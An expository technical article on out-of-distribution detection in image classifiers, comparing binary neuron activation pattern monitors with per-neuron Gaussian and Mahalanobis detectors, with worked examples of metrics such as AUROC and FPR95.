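# Out-of-distribution detection: binary neuron activation patterns compared with Gaussian models of activations

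## Detecting unfamiliar inputs from hidden activations

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means recognising inputs that are unlike a machine-learning model's training data. Inputs that resemble the training data are called in-distribution (ID). Engineers use OOD detection mainly for safety. A runtime monitor, which is a program that runs alongside the model, raises an alarm when an input looks too unfamiliar for the model's output to be trusted. Some monitors compare the values that a new input produces inside a neural network with those that the training data produced.

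The need for detection is clearest in classifiers, which assign every input to one of a fixed list of classes and cannot reject any. A cat-and-dog classifier must label a photograph of an aeroplane as a cat or a dog. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that it may even do so confidently if the aeroplane shares the features that separate cats from dogs.

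The confidence comes from the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each of the network's raw outputs and divides each result by their total, giving positive numbers that add up to one. All of the probability goes to known classes, so none is left for "something else". Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, gave 10,000 pictures of clothing to a classifier for MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. For around 4,000 of them, the classifier put a probability between 0.95 and 1 on some digit. Olber, Radlak and colleagues (2022), in *Detection of out-of-distribution samples using binary neuron activation patterns*, trace such failures to training, which never teaches a network to lower its confidence on OOD inputs. Confidence is still useful as a warning sign, and Li, Lu and colleagues count it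 among the most competitive simple detectors. But it is only one number, and the layers before the output hold much more information.

### Inside a small classifier

*Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka, 2018) uses a small digit classifier made of layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by weights, then adds up the products and a constant to get its pre-activation, z. It then applies a nonlinear function, here ReLU, to get its activation. ReLU returns max(0, z), so positive values stay the same and negative values become zero. A neuron with a pre-activation of 2.3 has an activation of 2.3 and is on, while a neuron with a pre-activation of −0.7 has an activation of 0 and is off.

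The first layers are convolutional. In each, a small filter, here 5 by 5, slides across the image and computes a weighted sum at every position, always with the same weights. The grid of results is a channel, and each channel has its own filter. An MNIST image is 28 by 28 pixels, so a filter that stays inside the image has 24 × 24 positions, and its channel holds 576 values. The network's first layer has 40 channels and its second has 20. After each layer, a pooling step shrinks the grids by keeping only the largest value in every 2-by-2 block.

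The next layers are fully connected, which means that every neuron receives all the numbers from the layer before. They have 320, 160, 80 and 40 neurons, and the output layer has ten, one for each digit. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka monitored the layer of 40, which is the penultimate layer. Its activations for any image form a list of 40 numbers, and the output layer uses only these numbers to classify the image. The network labelled 98.81% of validation images correctly.

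*Gaussian-based runtime detection of out-of-distribution inputs for neural networks* (Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues, 2021) used the same arrangement of layers for a Gaussian detector, so both approaches compared below have been used with this small network.

### From recorded activations to an alarm

Both kinds of detector follow the same procedure, and neither requires changing the network. The engineer runs the training images through the trained network and records the activations at a chosen layer, often grouped by class. The full record would be large and hard to compare with new activations, so the engineer condenses it into a summary. When a new image arrives, the network classifies it as usual, while the detector reads the same layer and computes a score for how badly the activations fit the summary. If the score exceeds a fixed alarm threshold, the detector flags the image as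 OOD.

Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka recorded activations only from training images that the network had classified correctly, reasoning that mistakes do not represent its normal behaviour. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, later tested this precaution on a box monitor, which accepts an input only if its activations lie within ranges seen in training. Across 54 test scenarios, leaving out the misclassified training images slightly raised the average share of network errors caught, from 0.75 to 0.77, and left the precision of the alarms at 0.68.

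The two families summarize activations differently. A binary detector keeps one bit per neuron or channel, on or off, so the 40 activations of the penultimate layer become a string of 40 bits. It flags an input as unfamiliar if its string differs in many places from every string on record. The NAP detector of Olber and colleagues is the main example. A Gaussian detector keeps the typical size of the activations and their spread. The per-neuron Gaussian monitor of Hashemi and colleagues does this for each neuron separately and counts how many neurons have activations within their usual interval. The Mahalanobis detector fits all the neurons of a layer jointly, so it also accounts for how they vary together.

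Whichever summary it uses, the detector measures whether the activations are unusual, which is only indirect evidence about the input. Li and colleagues made this their central objection in 2025. They trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. Its training had not required it to learn to tell dogs from cats. The dogs' activations largely overlapped with the cats', and no summary of activations can recover a distinction the network did not make.

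### New classes and altered images

An input can differ from the training data in two ways. Under semantic shift, it belongs to a class that was absent from training, such as a letter shown to a digit classifier, so none of the classifier's possible answers is correct. Under covariate shift, the class is known but the image looks different because of fog, noise, a change of lighting or a new camera, and the classifier could still label it correctly.

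Studies disagree about whether covariate shift should count as OOD. *COOkeD* (2025), which presents a detector built from several classifiers, treats altered images of known classes as ID because the classifier should be able to label them. *Monitizer* (Azeem, Grobelna and colleagues, 2024), a software tool for tuning and comparing monitors, counts noisy, rotated and colour-inverted digits as OOD, along with new classes. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* (2022) objects to calling altered images ID because they can also make a classifier fail. Some experiments therefore count an alarm on a badly overexposed photo of a cat as correct, while others count it as a false alarm.

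There is also no natural boundary between in-distribution and out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs. Guérin and colleagues brightened the test images of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, by increasing factors. The network's accuracy fell from 93.7% on the originals to 80.4%, 55.2% and then 37.9%. Someone has to decide how much brightening makes an image OOD.

Inputs from new classes are near-OOD if they closely resemble the training classes and far-OOD if they plainly do not, though exact definitions vary. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) defines a near class only by its semantic similarity to the known ones. *COOkeD* adds that far-OOD data also differ strongly in appearance. A detector can then succeed on far-OOD images by reacting to their style, without any sensitivity to the new class. For a digit classifier, Japanese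 characters drawn in the same white-on-black format are a near case and colour photographs are a far one. Hashemi and colleagues built an even nearer test by training on some of the digits and using the rest as OOD inputs.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

The operator of a safety-critical system usually wants to know whether the network's answer is wrong. Guérin and colleagues call detecting these errors out-of-model-scope detection, where a model's scope is the set of inputs it gets right. This differs from OOD detection because a network can label a brightened photograph correctly and mislabel an ordinary one.

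To see how much this matters, they used the known ID and OOD labels to simulate a perfect OOD detector, then measured the share of the network's errors it caught across 27 OOD datasets and two network designs. When the OOD images came from new classes, the median share was still below 0.93, and all the missed errors were on ID images. With altered images and adversarial ones (images changed on purpose to cause a mistake), the share was lower, and the detector also rejected many correct answers.

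The aims of detecting OOD inputs and detecting classifier errors conflict most directly over ID images that the network misclassifies. An alarm on such an image counts as a false alarm in an OOD test but as a success in an error-detection test. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) argues that most OOD studies state their purpose as detecting classifier failures but then test against a label unrelated to the classifier. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection & Applications With Ablated Learned Temperature Energy* (2024), every detector tested on CIFAR-10 was much better at distinguishing OOD images from correctly classified ID images than from misclassified ones. Some of the false alarms in the OOD literature therefore flag real classification errors, which an operator would want to know about.

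Results on misclassification can also be mistaken for results on OOD detection. The 2018 results of Cheng and colleagues are founding evidence for binary patterns, but they concern misclassified digits and include no OOD inputs. At its most tolerant setting, the monitor flagged 0.6% of validation images, and the network had misclassified 31.66% of those. In a batch of 10,000 images, that means 60 alarms, 19 of them justified. The network misclassifies about 119 images in such a batch, so the monitor misses roughly 100 errors. An alarm is informative, since the network misclassifies only about 1% of images overall, but the monitor catches only about one error in six. These results don't establish how it would respond to OOD inputs such as images of clothing.

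Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, propose reclassifying every monitor that reads hidden layers as an error detector. They argue that unusual activations may come from an unusual input or from the network processing an ordinary one incorrectly, and that a monitor cannot distinguish the two cases. The argument is sound and applies to both binary and Gaussian detectors. Still, most published figures for both families come from tests against OOD labels, so they have to be read as measures of OOD detection. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, offer a practical compromise, which is to accept an answer only if the input passes a threshold on an OOD score and the prediction passes another on a confidence score. Adding the OOD score helped considerably on far-OOD inputs but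 only marginally on near-OOD ones.

### Measuring a detector

Suppose that a test set holds 1,000 ID images and 200 OOD images, and that a detector with a certain alarm threshold gives these counts:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID images | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |
| OOD images | 120 | 80 | 200 |

The detection rate is the share of OOD images that raise an alarm, here 120 out of 200, or 60%. The false-alarm rate is usually the share of ID images that raise one, here 50 out of 1,000, or 5%. Hashemi and colleagues instead define it in their text as a share of all flagged inputs, which here would be 50 out of 170, or 29%. That figure would drop to 17% if the test set held twice as many OOD images, even with the same detector. However, they set the threshold at a quantile of the ID data, which fits the usual definition better.

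FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs wrongly accepted when the alarm threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs. The threshold in the table accepts 95% of ID inputs and 80 of the 200 OOD inputs, so FPR95 is 40%. FPR stands for false positive rate, which can be confusing at first because "positive" here means accepted as ID. A lower FPR95 is better. For example, Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, reported reducing it from 34.7% to 4.3% for a CIFAR-10 network given images from another collection.

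AUROC doesn't require choosing a threshold. It is the fraction of all possible pairs of one OOD image and one ID image in which the detector rates the OOD image as more unfamiliar. If that happens in 180,000 of 200,000 pairs, the AUROC is 0.9. Ties count as half, which matters for detectors whose scores are small whole numbers, such as a count of differing bits. AUROC is also the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots detection rate against false-alarm rate as the threshold changes. A high AUROC shows that the scores rank inputs well, but not that a good threshold could have been chosen in advance.

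Random scores give an expected AUROC of 0.5. The Mahalanobis detector scored 0.537 on the dogs described above, so its scores carried almost no information. An AUROC near 0 means that nearly every OOD input received a more ordinary score than nearly every ID input. The scores then separate the two groups almost perfectly, but in the wrong direction. Reversing the sign of the scores changes an AUROC of a to 1 − a.

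Azeem and colleagues tested the per-neuron Gaussian monitor with MNIST as the ID data. Its AUROC was 0 on colour-inverted digits and 0.48 on digits with Gaussian noise. In a separate experiment, they tuned the monitor's settings and thresholds, and it then flagged 29% of ordinary digits, 29% of noisy ones and 100% of inverted ones. The equal rates for ordinary and noisy digits are consistent with an AUROC near 0.5, but the inverted digits were perfectly detectable despite their AUROC of 0. That AUROC was probably 0 because the scores were read in the wrong direction. The monitor counts neurons that lie within their usual interval, so a high count marks a familiar input, and software that treats high scores as signs of unfamiliar inputs will reverse the ranking.

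Other reversals are genuine. Li, Lu and colleagues cite several studies in which generative models, which learn to estimate how probable an input is, assigned higher probabilities to OOD inputs than to ID ones. Flipping the sign of the score would raise the AUROC above 0.5 in such a case, but knowing to flip it would require examples of the OOD inputs.

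## How binary activation patterns are recorded and compared

The monitor Cheng and colleagues published in 2018 records binary patterns in small fully connected layers. Olber and colleagues' NAP detector extends the idea to large convolutional networks, but its bits mean something different.

### The 2018 monitor

Cheng and colleagues chose a ReLU layer near the output, where neurons tend to respond to high-level features of the image. They interpret each neuron's on–off bit as the presence or absence of a feature. The 40 monitored neurons in the digit classifier allow 2^40 (about 1.1 trillion) patterns.

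The monitor keeps a separate set of patterns for each class. The set for the digit 7 contains the patterns of all the training sevens that the network classified correctly. When the network later labels a new image as a 7, the monitor checks only this set for the image's pattern. A pattern found only in the set for the digit 1 therefore raises an alarm if the network labels the image as a 7.

Requiring an exact match is too strict. In a test on traffic signs, about a third of ordinary validation images had patterns that were missing from the set. Cheng and colleagues therefore enlarge each set into a γ-comfort zone, which includes every pattern within a Hamming distance γ of a recorded one. With γ = 0 the zone contains only recorded patterns, and each increase of γ by one adds all the patterns that differ in a single bit from one already in the zone.

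Suppose that a layer has three neurons and that training produced only the pattern 001. The algorithm takes each position in turn and makes its bit irrelevant, an operation known as existential quantification. This gives three results, in which a dash stands for either value:

- Freeing the first bit gives {-01}, which contains 001 and 101.
- Freeing the second bit gives {0-1}, which contains 001 and 011.
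- Freeing the third bit gives {00-}, which contains 000 and 001.

Together they contain 001 and its three neighbours, 101, 011 and 000. A second round adds 111, 100 and 010, so with γ = 2 only 110 remains outside. Such a monitor would hardly ever raise an alarm, but with longer patterns the same γ covers a much smaller share of the possibilities. In a 40-neuron layer, γ = 2 expands one pattern to 1 + 40 + 780 = 821 patterns, out of about 1.1 trillion possible ones.

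An alarm from this monitor proves that no correctly classified training image of the class produced a pattern within γ bits of the new one, because the set contains all of those images' patterns. Cheng and colleagues argue that statistical detectors cannot give such a guarantee and that it should make safety certification easier. However, an alarm does not prove that an image is OOD, because an ordinary image can also trigger one. The monitor also misses any OOD image whose pattern is within γ bits of a recorded one.

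### Storing the patterns in a decision diagram

Cheng and colleagues store each set as a binary decision diagram, which works like a flowchart. Each step tests one bit and branches on 0 or 1, and every route ends in either "in the set" or "not in the set". The diagram stays small because routes merge when their remaining steps are identical, and because it omits any test whose result makes no difference.

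For the enlarged set {000, 001, 011, 101}, a full tree would need seven tests: one of the first bit, two of the second and four of the third. The diagram needs only four:

1. Test the first bit. If it is 0, go to test 2, and if it is 1, go to test 3.
2. Test the second bit. If it is 0, accept the pattern, since the third bit no longer matters. If it is 1, go to test 4.
3. Test the second bit. If it is 0, go to test 4, and if it is 1, reject the pattern.
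4. Test the third bit. Accept a 1 and reject a 0.

No route through the diagram tests the same bit twice, so looking up a 40-bit pattern takes at most 40 steps, no matter how many patterns the set contains. The diagram's size depends on the order in which it tests the bits. Finding the best order is NP-complete, as Cheng and colleagues note in their 2023 tutorial, so software uses heuristics to choose one.

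In practice, decision diagrams can handle up to about 200 variables, so only some of the neurons in larger layers can be monitored. The 2018 method selects the neurons that most influence the output. For each neuron i, it computes the derivative ∂n_c/∂n_i, the rate at which the output for class c changes with that neuron's activation, and keeps the neurons with the largest derivatives in absolute value. In the penultimate layer, this derivative is the weight from the neuron to the output, provided no nonlinear function follows. If the output for "stop sign" is 2.0a₁ − 1.5a₂ + 0.1a₃, the monitor would check neurons 1 and 2 and allow any value for neuron 3.

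In the traffic-sign test, Cheng and colleagues monitored only the stop-sign class, using 21 of the 84 neurons in a layer. The full layer would have been within the limit, but leaving neurons out also makes a monitor more tolerant, because an unmonitored neuron cannot cause an alarm.

Choosing neurons by their influence on the output is questionable for OOD detection. Neuron 3 might be off for every stop sign in the training data and turn on for an unfamiliar object, but a monitor that excluded it for having little influence would miss the change. The 2023 tutorial by Cheng and colleagues describes an alternative that keeps the neurons whose pre-activations were always above zero, or always below zero, for a given class, and counts how many deviate. Such a deviation is unusual even if the neuron has little effect on the output.

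The limit on variables also rules out most convolutional layers. The 2018 definition covers them in principle, because a convolutional layer is equivalent to a fully connected layer with mostly zero weights. But even the first layer of the small digit classifier would need a pattern of 40 × 576 = 23,040 bits.

### The NAP detector

Olber and colleagues shorten the patterns of convolutional layers by reducing each channel to one number, and they store the patterns in a plain list instead of a decision diagram. Using every value from a layer with 512 channels, each a 28-by-28 grid, would give a pattern of 401,408 bits. Pooling replaces each channel with its largest or average value, which leaves 512 numbers. They recommend the largest value, which worked better in their tests. It records the strongest response anywhere in the image but not where it occurred. Fully connected layers need no pooling.

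The sign of a pooled value may carry little information. After ReLU, a channel's maximum is above zero if even one of its 784 positions is active, so many channels could be on for almost every image. The NAP detector therefore sets its binarisation threshold at a percentile, p, of the activation values.

The paper describes this percentile in two incompatible ways. In one passage, it is calculated over the values within a single activation pattern, so the threshold changes from image to image. In another, it is calculated over a dataset, which would give each channel its own fixed threshold. Olber and colleagues' slides on the method support the within-pattern version, since they describe setting the smallest p% of activations in the vector to zero and replacing the remaining positive values with 1. *Detecting Out-of-distribution Objects Using Neuron Activation Patterns* (Olber, Radlak and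 colleagues, 2023), a follow-up on object detection, describes the original method in the same way.

Suppose that pooling a layer with ten channels gives these values:

0.1, 2.0, 0.4, 3.1, 0.9, 0.2, 1.4, 0.6, 0.3, 0.8

All ten values are positive, so a pattern of signs would be 1111111111. With p = 70, the detector sets the seven smallest values to zero and keeps 2.0, 3.1 and 1.4, which gives 0101001000. Doubling all ten values would leave this pattern unchanged. But if only the fifth value rose from 0.9 to 1.5, two bits would change, because the fifth channel would displace the seventh from the top three even though the seventh's value stayed the same.

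A 1 therefore means that the channel ranked among the strongest for that image. Every image with enough positive channels has the same number of ones, about 51 with 512 channels and p = 90. An image with fewer positive channels has fewer ones, and its bits match the signs of the activations only in that case.

A fixed number of ones also affects the Hamming distance. If two patterns each have k ones and share s of them, they differ in 2(k − s) positions, which is twice the number of channels that dropped out of the top group from one pattern to the other. For example, two patterns with 51 ones each are 20 bits apart if they share 41 ones, and 102 bits apart if they share none.

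Olber and colleagues store a pattern for every training image, with a separate list for each layer and class. For a new image, the detector finds the smallest Hamming distance between the image's pattern and the stored ones. The paper's formula searches the patterns of all classes, but the slides and the follow-up restrict the search to the class that the network predicted. To compute each distance, the detector combines the two patterns with XOR, which gives 1 wherever two bits differ, and counts the ones. A graphics processor can do this for many patterns at once, and it was fast enough for real-time use in tests by Olber and colleagues. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, so searching one class takes 5,000 comparisons per layer. The patterns of all 50,000 training images take up 3.2 megabytes for a layer of 512 channels.

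A list and a decision diagram that store the same patterns raise the same alarms, because a pattern lies outside the γ-comfort zone exactly when its distance to the nearest stored pattern exceeds γ. A list can hold patterns that are too long for a diagram. It also gives the distance itself, so the engineer can change the alarm threshold without rebuilding anything. However, a full search of the list takes longer with each added training image, while a diagram's maximum lookup time does not depend on the number of images. For very large training sets, Olber and colleagues suggest search structures such as ball trees, which avoid comparing every pattern.

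Using the smallest distance makes the detector sensitive to individual training images, since one odd image on the list can make similar inputs look familiar. In a follow-up, Olber and colleagues compared the smallest distance with the average distance to all the patterns of the class. For one object detector, averaging raised the AUROC from 0.710 to 0.766 when the patterns came from the features entering the detection head, the part that labels and locates objects. In the best layer of the head, averaging made almost no difference (0.771 against 0.773). Plain on–off bits also did slightly better there than bits set at higher percentiles, even for pooled features, so ranking the channels does not always help.

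The original NAP detector combines several layers because no single layer was best for every network and dataset. Olber and colleagues tune each layer's pooling, percentile and alarm threshold on a validation set that includes OOD images, then keep the k best-performing layers, where k is odd. This tuning gives the NAP detector more information about unfamiliar inputs than the 2018 monitor, which needs only ID data.

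There are two ways to combine the layers. One is to add up how far each layer's distance exceeds its threshold:

score = Σ (dₗ − τₗ)

Here dₗ is the smallest distance in layer l, and τₗ is that layer's alarm threshold. Both are scaled because ten differing bits mean more in a 64-bit pattern than in a 512-bit one. The other method is a majority vote among the layers, each of which decides separately whether the image is OOD.

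Summing the differences across layers and taking a vote among the layers can give different results. If three layers have differences of +0.10, −0.02 and −0.03, the sum is +0.05, so a cut-off of zero would flag the image as out-of-distribution. A majority vote would accept it, because two of the three differences are negative. Voting ignores the size of each difference, so one very unusual layer can't outweigh the others as it can in a sum.

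### Whether on and off are enough

Olber and colleagues use a theorem about training to justify ignoring the size of activations. Training adjusts each weight according to a gradient, which is the rate at which the network's error changes with that weight. If a ReLU neuron is off for an input, that input contributes nothing to the gradients for the neuron's incoming weights. They conclude that binary patterns may represent in-distribution data well enough for a detector to work without the activation values.

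The theorem is correct, because ReLU's output stays at zero when a negative pre-activation changes slightly. But it only concerns neurons that are off. Olber, Radlak and colleagues, in *Supplementary material for Detection of out-of-distribution samples using binary neuron activation patterns*, also derive the gradient for neurons that are on. For the weight from neuron m to neuron n, it is

∂E/∂w = (∂E/∂aₙ) · aₘ

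where E is the error, aₙ is the activation of neuron n and aₘ is the activation that arrives from neuron m. If ∂E/∂aₙ is 0.5, an incoming activation of 0.1 gives a gradient of 0.05, while an incoming activation of 5 gives 2.5. Neuron m has a bit of 1 in both cases, but the second gradient is 50 times as large. Training therefore does depend on the size of activations, and the theorem gives no reason to discard it.

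The theorem does not apply to most of the NAP detector's zeros, because with p = 90 a channel can have a bit of 0 and still be active, though less active than the strongest channels. Such a channel can receive a gradient.

Olber and colleagues also cite theoretical work showing that ReLU networks use far fewer activation patterns than their number of neurons would allow. This makes it more practical to memorise the patterns, but it does not show that OOD inputs produce new ones. A network that produces few patterns may well produce an already recorded one for an OOD input.

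In *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*, Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026) give a better argument for comparing patterns. If every bit in a ReLU network is fixed, each neuron either passes its pre-activation on unchanged or outputs zero. The network then reduces to a linear formula, y = Ax + b, and all inputs with the same pattern share the same matrix A. Yahiaoui and colleagues prove that flipping one bit changes A by a matrix of rank one, so it adds or removes a single direction of influence. In a network with one hidden layer, this change is the product of the neuron's outgoing and incoming weights. If two patterns differ in d bits, the difference between their matrices therefore has rank at most d.

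Hamming distance therefore sets an upper limit on the number of independent ways the network's calculation can differ between two inputs. It does not measure the size of the difference, since a neuron with an outgoing weight of 0.01 counts as much as one with a weight of 3. This limit also requires on–off bits from the whole network, so it does not apply directly to a single layer or to the NAP detector's ranks.

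Yahiaoui and colleagues also ran an experiment that bears on whether size matters. Their detector is a box monitor that counts how many features lie outside the ranges seen in training. One version used only on–off information, namely the share of positions in each channel with a positive pre-activation. Two others used each channel's smallest or largest pre-activation, rescaled relative to the other channels. The AUROCs below are for networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes:

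| Feature of each channel | CIFAR-10, far-OOD | CIFAR-10, near-OOD | CIFAR-100, far-OOD | CIFAR-100, near-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of positions that are on | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.72 |
| Smallest pre-activation | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| Largest pre-activation | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.76 |

On-off information was the best feature for far-OOD inputs on CIFAR-10 and close to the best in two other tests, but it was clearly the worst for near-OOD inputs on CIFAR-100. So the claim that bits are enough is roughly right for only some tasks. A single bit per channel also contains less information than the share used here.

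### More than one bit per neuron

Using more than one bit per neuron keeps some information about the size of its activation. *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, 2020) gives each neuron two bits, which mark four ranges separated by three thresholds. With thresholds of 0, 1 and 4, activations of 0, 0.5, 2.3 and 7 become 00, 01, 10 and 11. A single on–off bit would give 0, 1, 1 and 1.

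The scheme includes simpler monitors as special cases. If only the middle threshold is finite, it records only whether a neuron is on or off. If the middle and upper thresholds are the smallest and largest values seen in training, every training value has the code 10, and any other code means the value is outside the training range.

Using two bits per neuron instead of one halves the number of neurons a decision diagram can cover, so a diagram limited to 200 variables can cover only 100 neurons. Hamming distance also loses its physical meaning, as Cheng and colleagues point out in the tutorial. The codes 01 and 10 represent neighbouring ranges but differ in both bits, while 00 and 10 differ in only one bit even though another range lies between the two they represent.

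A thermometer code solves the distance problem. It writes the four levels as 000, 001, 011 and 111, so the number of differing bits equals the number of levels between two values. *TERMon* (2026), a monitor for AI on small devices, uses such a code. It reduces each input to eight numbers taken from the input itself, the intermediate activations and the output distribution. It then encodes these numbers and compares the result with patterns for the predicted class. It also combines the results over successive inputs to detect persistent problems. TERMon is related to the pattern monitors, but its eight summary numbers are a much coarser record than one bit for every neuron in a layer.

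Bits can also come from Gaussian models. *Explaining Predictions of Deep Neural Classifier via Activation Analysis* (2020) fits several Gaussian curves to the histogram of each neuron's activations. Each curve gives the neuron one bit, which is 1 if the activation lies in a range around the curve's mean. The method then uses Hamming distance to find the training images most similar to a new one. It is meant to explain predictions, but an out-of-distribution detector could use the same encoding.

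### Choosing which nearby patterns to accept

Enlarging a set by Hamming distance treats all bits alike. A neuron with a pre-activation of 8 would need a large change to turn off, while one at 0.01 could turn off after a slight change in lighting, yet γ = 1 allows either bit to flip. Cheng had this kind of problem on a laboratory race track, where small variations between images could cause too many false alarms. The solution was to work out which bits a small disturbance could flip.

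For each training image, the engineer chooses a maximum disturbance, Δ, to the pixels or to the values at an earlier layer. The method calculates lower and upper bounds for every monitored neuron. Suppose a neuron computes z = 2x₁ − x₂, and the disturbance can move x₁ between 0.9 and 1.1 and x₂ between 1.9 and 2.1. The smallest possible z is 2(0.9) − 2.1 = −0.3, and the largest is 2(1.1) − 1.9 = 0.3. With a binarisation threshold of zero, this neuron could be on or off, so its bit becomes a dash. If both bounds were above the threshold, the bit would be 1, and if neither were, it would be 0.

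A training image with the result 1--0 adds four patterns to the set. The decision diagram can represent them by testing only the first and last bits, so it stays a manageable size even with many dashes. The monitor is then also guaranteed never to raise an alarm for an input whose values at the chosen layer all lie within Δ of those of a training image.

On the race track, this method reduced false alarms from 0.62% to 0.125% of ordinary images. The monitor detected darkness, a construction site and ice on the track about as often as before, though Cheng gives no exact detection rates. Some monitors raised no false alarms but gave very few warnings of any kind. Loose bounds could cause this. The calculation above lets x₁ and x₂ vary independently, even though both may depend on the same pixels, so the intervals can be wider than necessary and turn too many bits into dashes.

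*ReLU Networks as Random Functions* (2025) chooses patterns by their probability instead. It models the pixels of each class of MNIST digits as a joint Gaussian and estimates the set of most likely patterns for that class in a network with three hidden layers of 16 neurons. The set can therefore include patterns that no training image produced. The experiment measured how many test digits had patterns in the set for their class. A more permissive setting increases this number, but high coverage of ordinary digits is not evidence of OOD detection, since a large enough set would also contain the patterns of OOD inputs.

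In June 2026, the tool Monitizer listed 18 methods under *Implemented Monitors*, including box, Gaussian and Mahalanobis monitors, but none based on binary patterns. The detector of Yahiaoui and colleagues uses on–off information, but mainly to group the training images. For fully connected networks, it groups each class's images by the Hamming distance between their patterns, then draws a box around each group's pre-activations. For convolutional networks, it groups images by the share of positions that are on in each channel. Grouping the images by other features changed the AUROC by less than 0.02, so on–off information had no special advantage for grouping.

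## How Gaussian models of activations score an input

The two Gaussian detectors can classify the same activations differently, one as in-distribution and the other as out-of-distribution. The per-neuron monitor of Hashemi and colleagues checks each neuron separately. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018) introduced the Mahalanobis detector, which scores a whole layer together.

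### One vote per neuron

To build the per-neuron monitor, the engineer runs the training images through the network and calculates each monitored neuron's mean activation, μ, and standard deviation, σ, for each class. For a new image, the monitor uses μ and σ for the class the network predicts. Each neuron whose activation lies between μ − kσ and μ + kσ counts as one vote that the image is ordinary. Hashemi and colleagues used k = 2 because a Gaussian variable lies within two standard deviations of its mean about 95% of the time. For example, if a neuron has a mean of 3.0 and a standard deviation of 0.5 for images of the digit 7, and the network labels a new image as a 7, the neuron adds a vote only if its activation is between 2.0 and 4.0.

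The monitor raises an alarm if the number of votes falls below a threshold. If it covers several layers, each layer has its own threshold, and the monitor raises an alarm if any layer has too few votes.

If the monitor required a vote from every neuron, it would raise too many false alarms to be useful. One of the networks in the 2021 experiments has a layer of 84 neurons. If their activations were independent and exactly Gaussian, each would lie in its interval with a probability of 0.9545. All 84 would do so with a probability of 0.9545^84, or about 0.02, so the monitor would raise an alarm on about 98% of ordinary images. Under the same assumptions, an ordinary image would get about 80 votes on average, and a threshold of 77 votes would accept 96% of them.

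Real neurons are not independent. If ten of them rise and fall together, one unusual feature in an image can remove ten votes at once, so the counts vary more than in this calculation. The engineer therefore has to set the threshold from the vote counts of real images.

A vote also does not measure how far an activation lies from the mean. If all 84 neurons were 1.9 standard deviations from their means, the image would still get every vote, although such a combination would be extraordinarily rare. For independent Gaussian neurons, the squared deviations, measured in standard deviations, should add up to about 84, but here they add up to 303. The Mahalanobis detector uses a similar sum, corrected for correlations between neurons.

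### From a Gaussian density to a distance

Lee and colleagues write the activations of a layer as a vector h with d entries. In a convolutional layer, each entry is the average over one channel. They assume that the vectors of each class c follow a multivariate Gaussian distribution with mean μ_c and covariance matrix Σ. The diagonal of Σ holds the variance of each entry, and the other positions hold the covariances, which show how pairs of entries vary together. The logarithm of the probability density is

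log p(h | c) = −½ [d log 2π + log det Σ + (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)]

The first term in the brackets is a constant. The second depends on the overall spread of the distribution and is the same for every class, because all the classes share one Σ. Only the third term depends on the image, and the class with the highest density is the one for which this term is smallest. The detector's score is therefore

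score(h) = min over c of (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

This is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean. The nearest class may differ from the class the network predicted, whereas the per-neuron monitor always uses the predicted class.

Fitting the model takes one pass through the training images. Each μ_c is the average vector of its class. To get Σ, the engineer subtracts the class mean from each vector, multiplies the result by its transpose, and averages these matrices over all the training images. Subtracting the class means keeps differences between classes from counting as variation within a class.

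If each class had its own covariance matrix, the second term would no longer cancel, so *Probabilistic Modeling of Deep Features for Out-of-Distribution and Adversarial Detection* (Ahuja, Ndiour and colleagues, 2019) uses the full log-density for such models. Suppose a feature has a standard deviation of 1 in class A and 10 in class B, and a new value lies 2 away from A's mean and 15 away from B's. Measured in standard deviations, the squared distances are 4 and 2.25, so B is closer by that measure. But A has the higher density, because B spreads its probability over a range ten times as wide.

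### What the inverse covariance does

Take two neurons that each have a variance of 1 and whose correlation is 0.9, so they nearly always rise and fall together. The table shows two activation vectors that are equally far from the class mean in ordinary distance:

| Deviation from the class mean | Squared ordinary distance | Votes in the per-neuron monitor | Squared Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
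| Both neurons 1 above | 2 | 2 of 2 | 1.05 |
| One neuron 1 above, the other 1 below | 2 | 2 of 2 | 20 |

Neither neuron's activation is unusual by itself in either case. The second combination is unusual only because the neurons moved in opposite directions, which they rarely did in training. The per-neuron monitor cannot detect this, but the Mahalanobis distance is 19 times as large for the second combination as for the first.

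With more neurons, the same effect applies to every direction in the space of activations. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, write the squared distance as

Σᵢ yᵢ² / λᵢ

where the sum runs over the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, which are perpendicular directions in which the data vary independently of one another in the Gaussian model. The deviation along direction i is yᵢ, and λᵢ is the variance of the training data along it. A deviation of 1 adds 0.1 to the score if the variance is 10, and 100 if the variance is 0.01. The detector is therefore most sensitive in the directions where training images hardly differ from one another.

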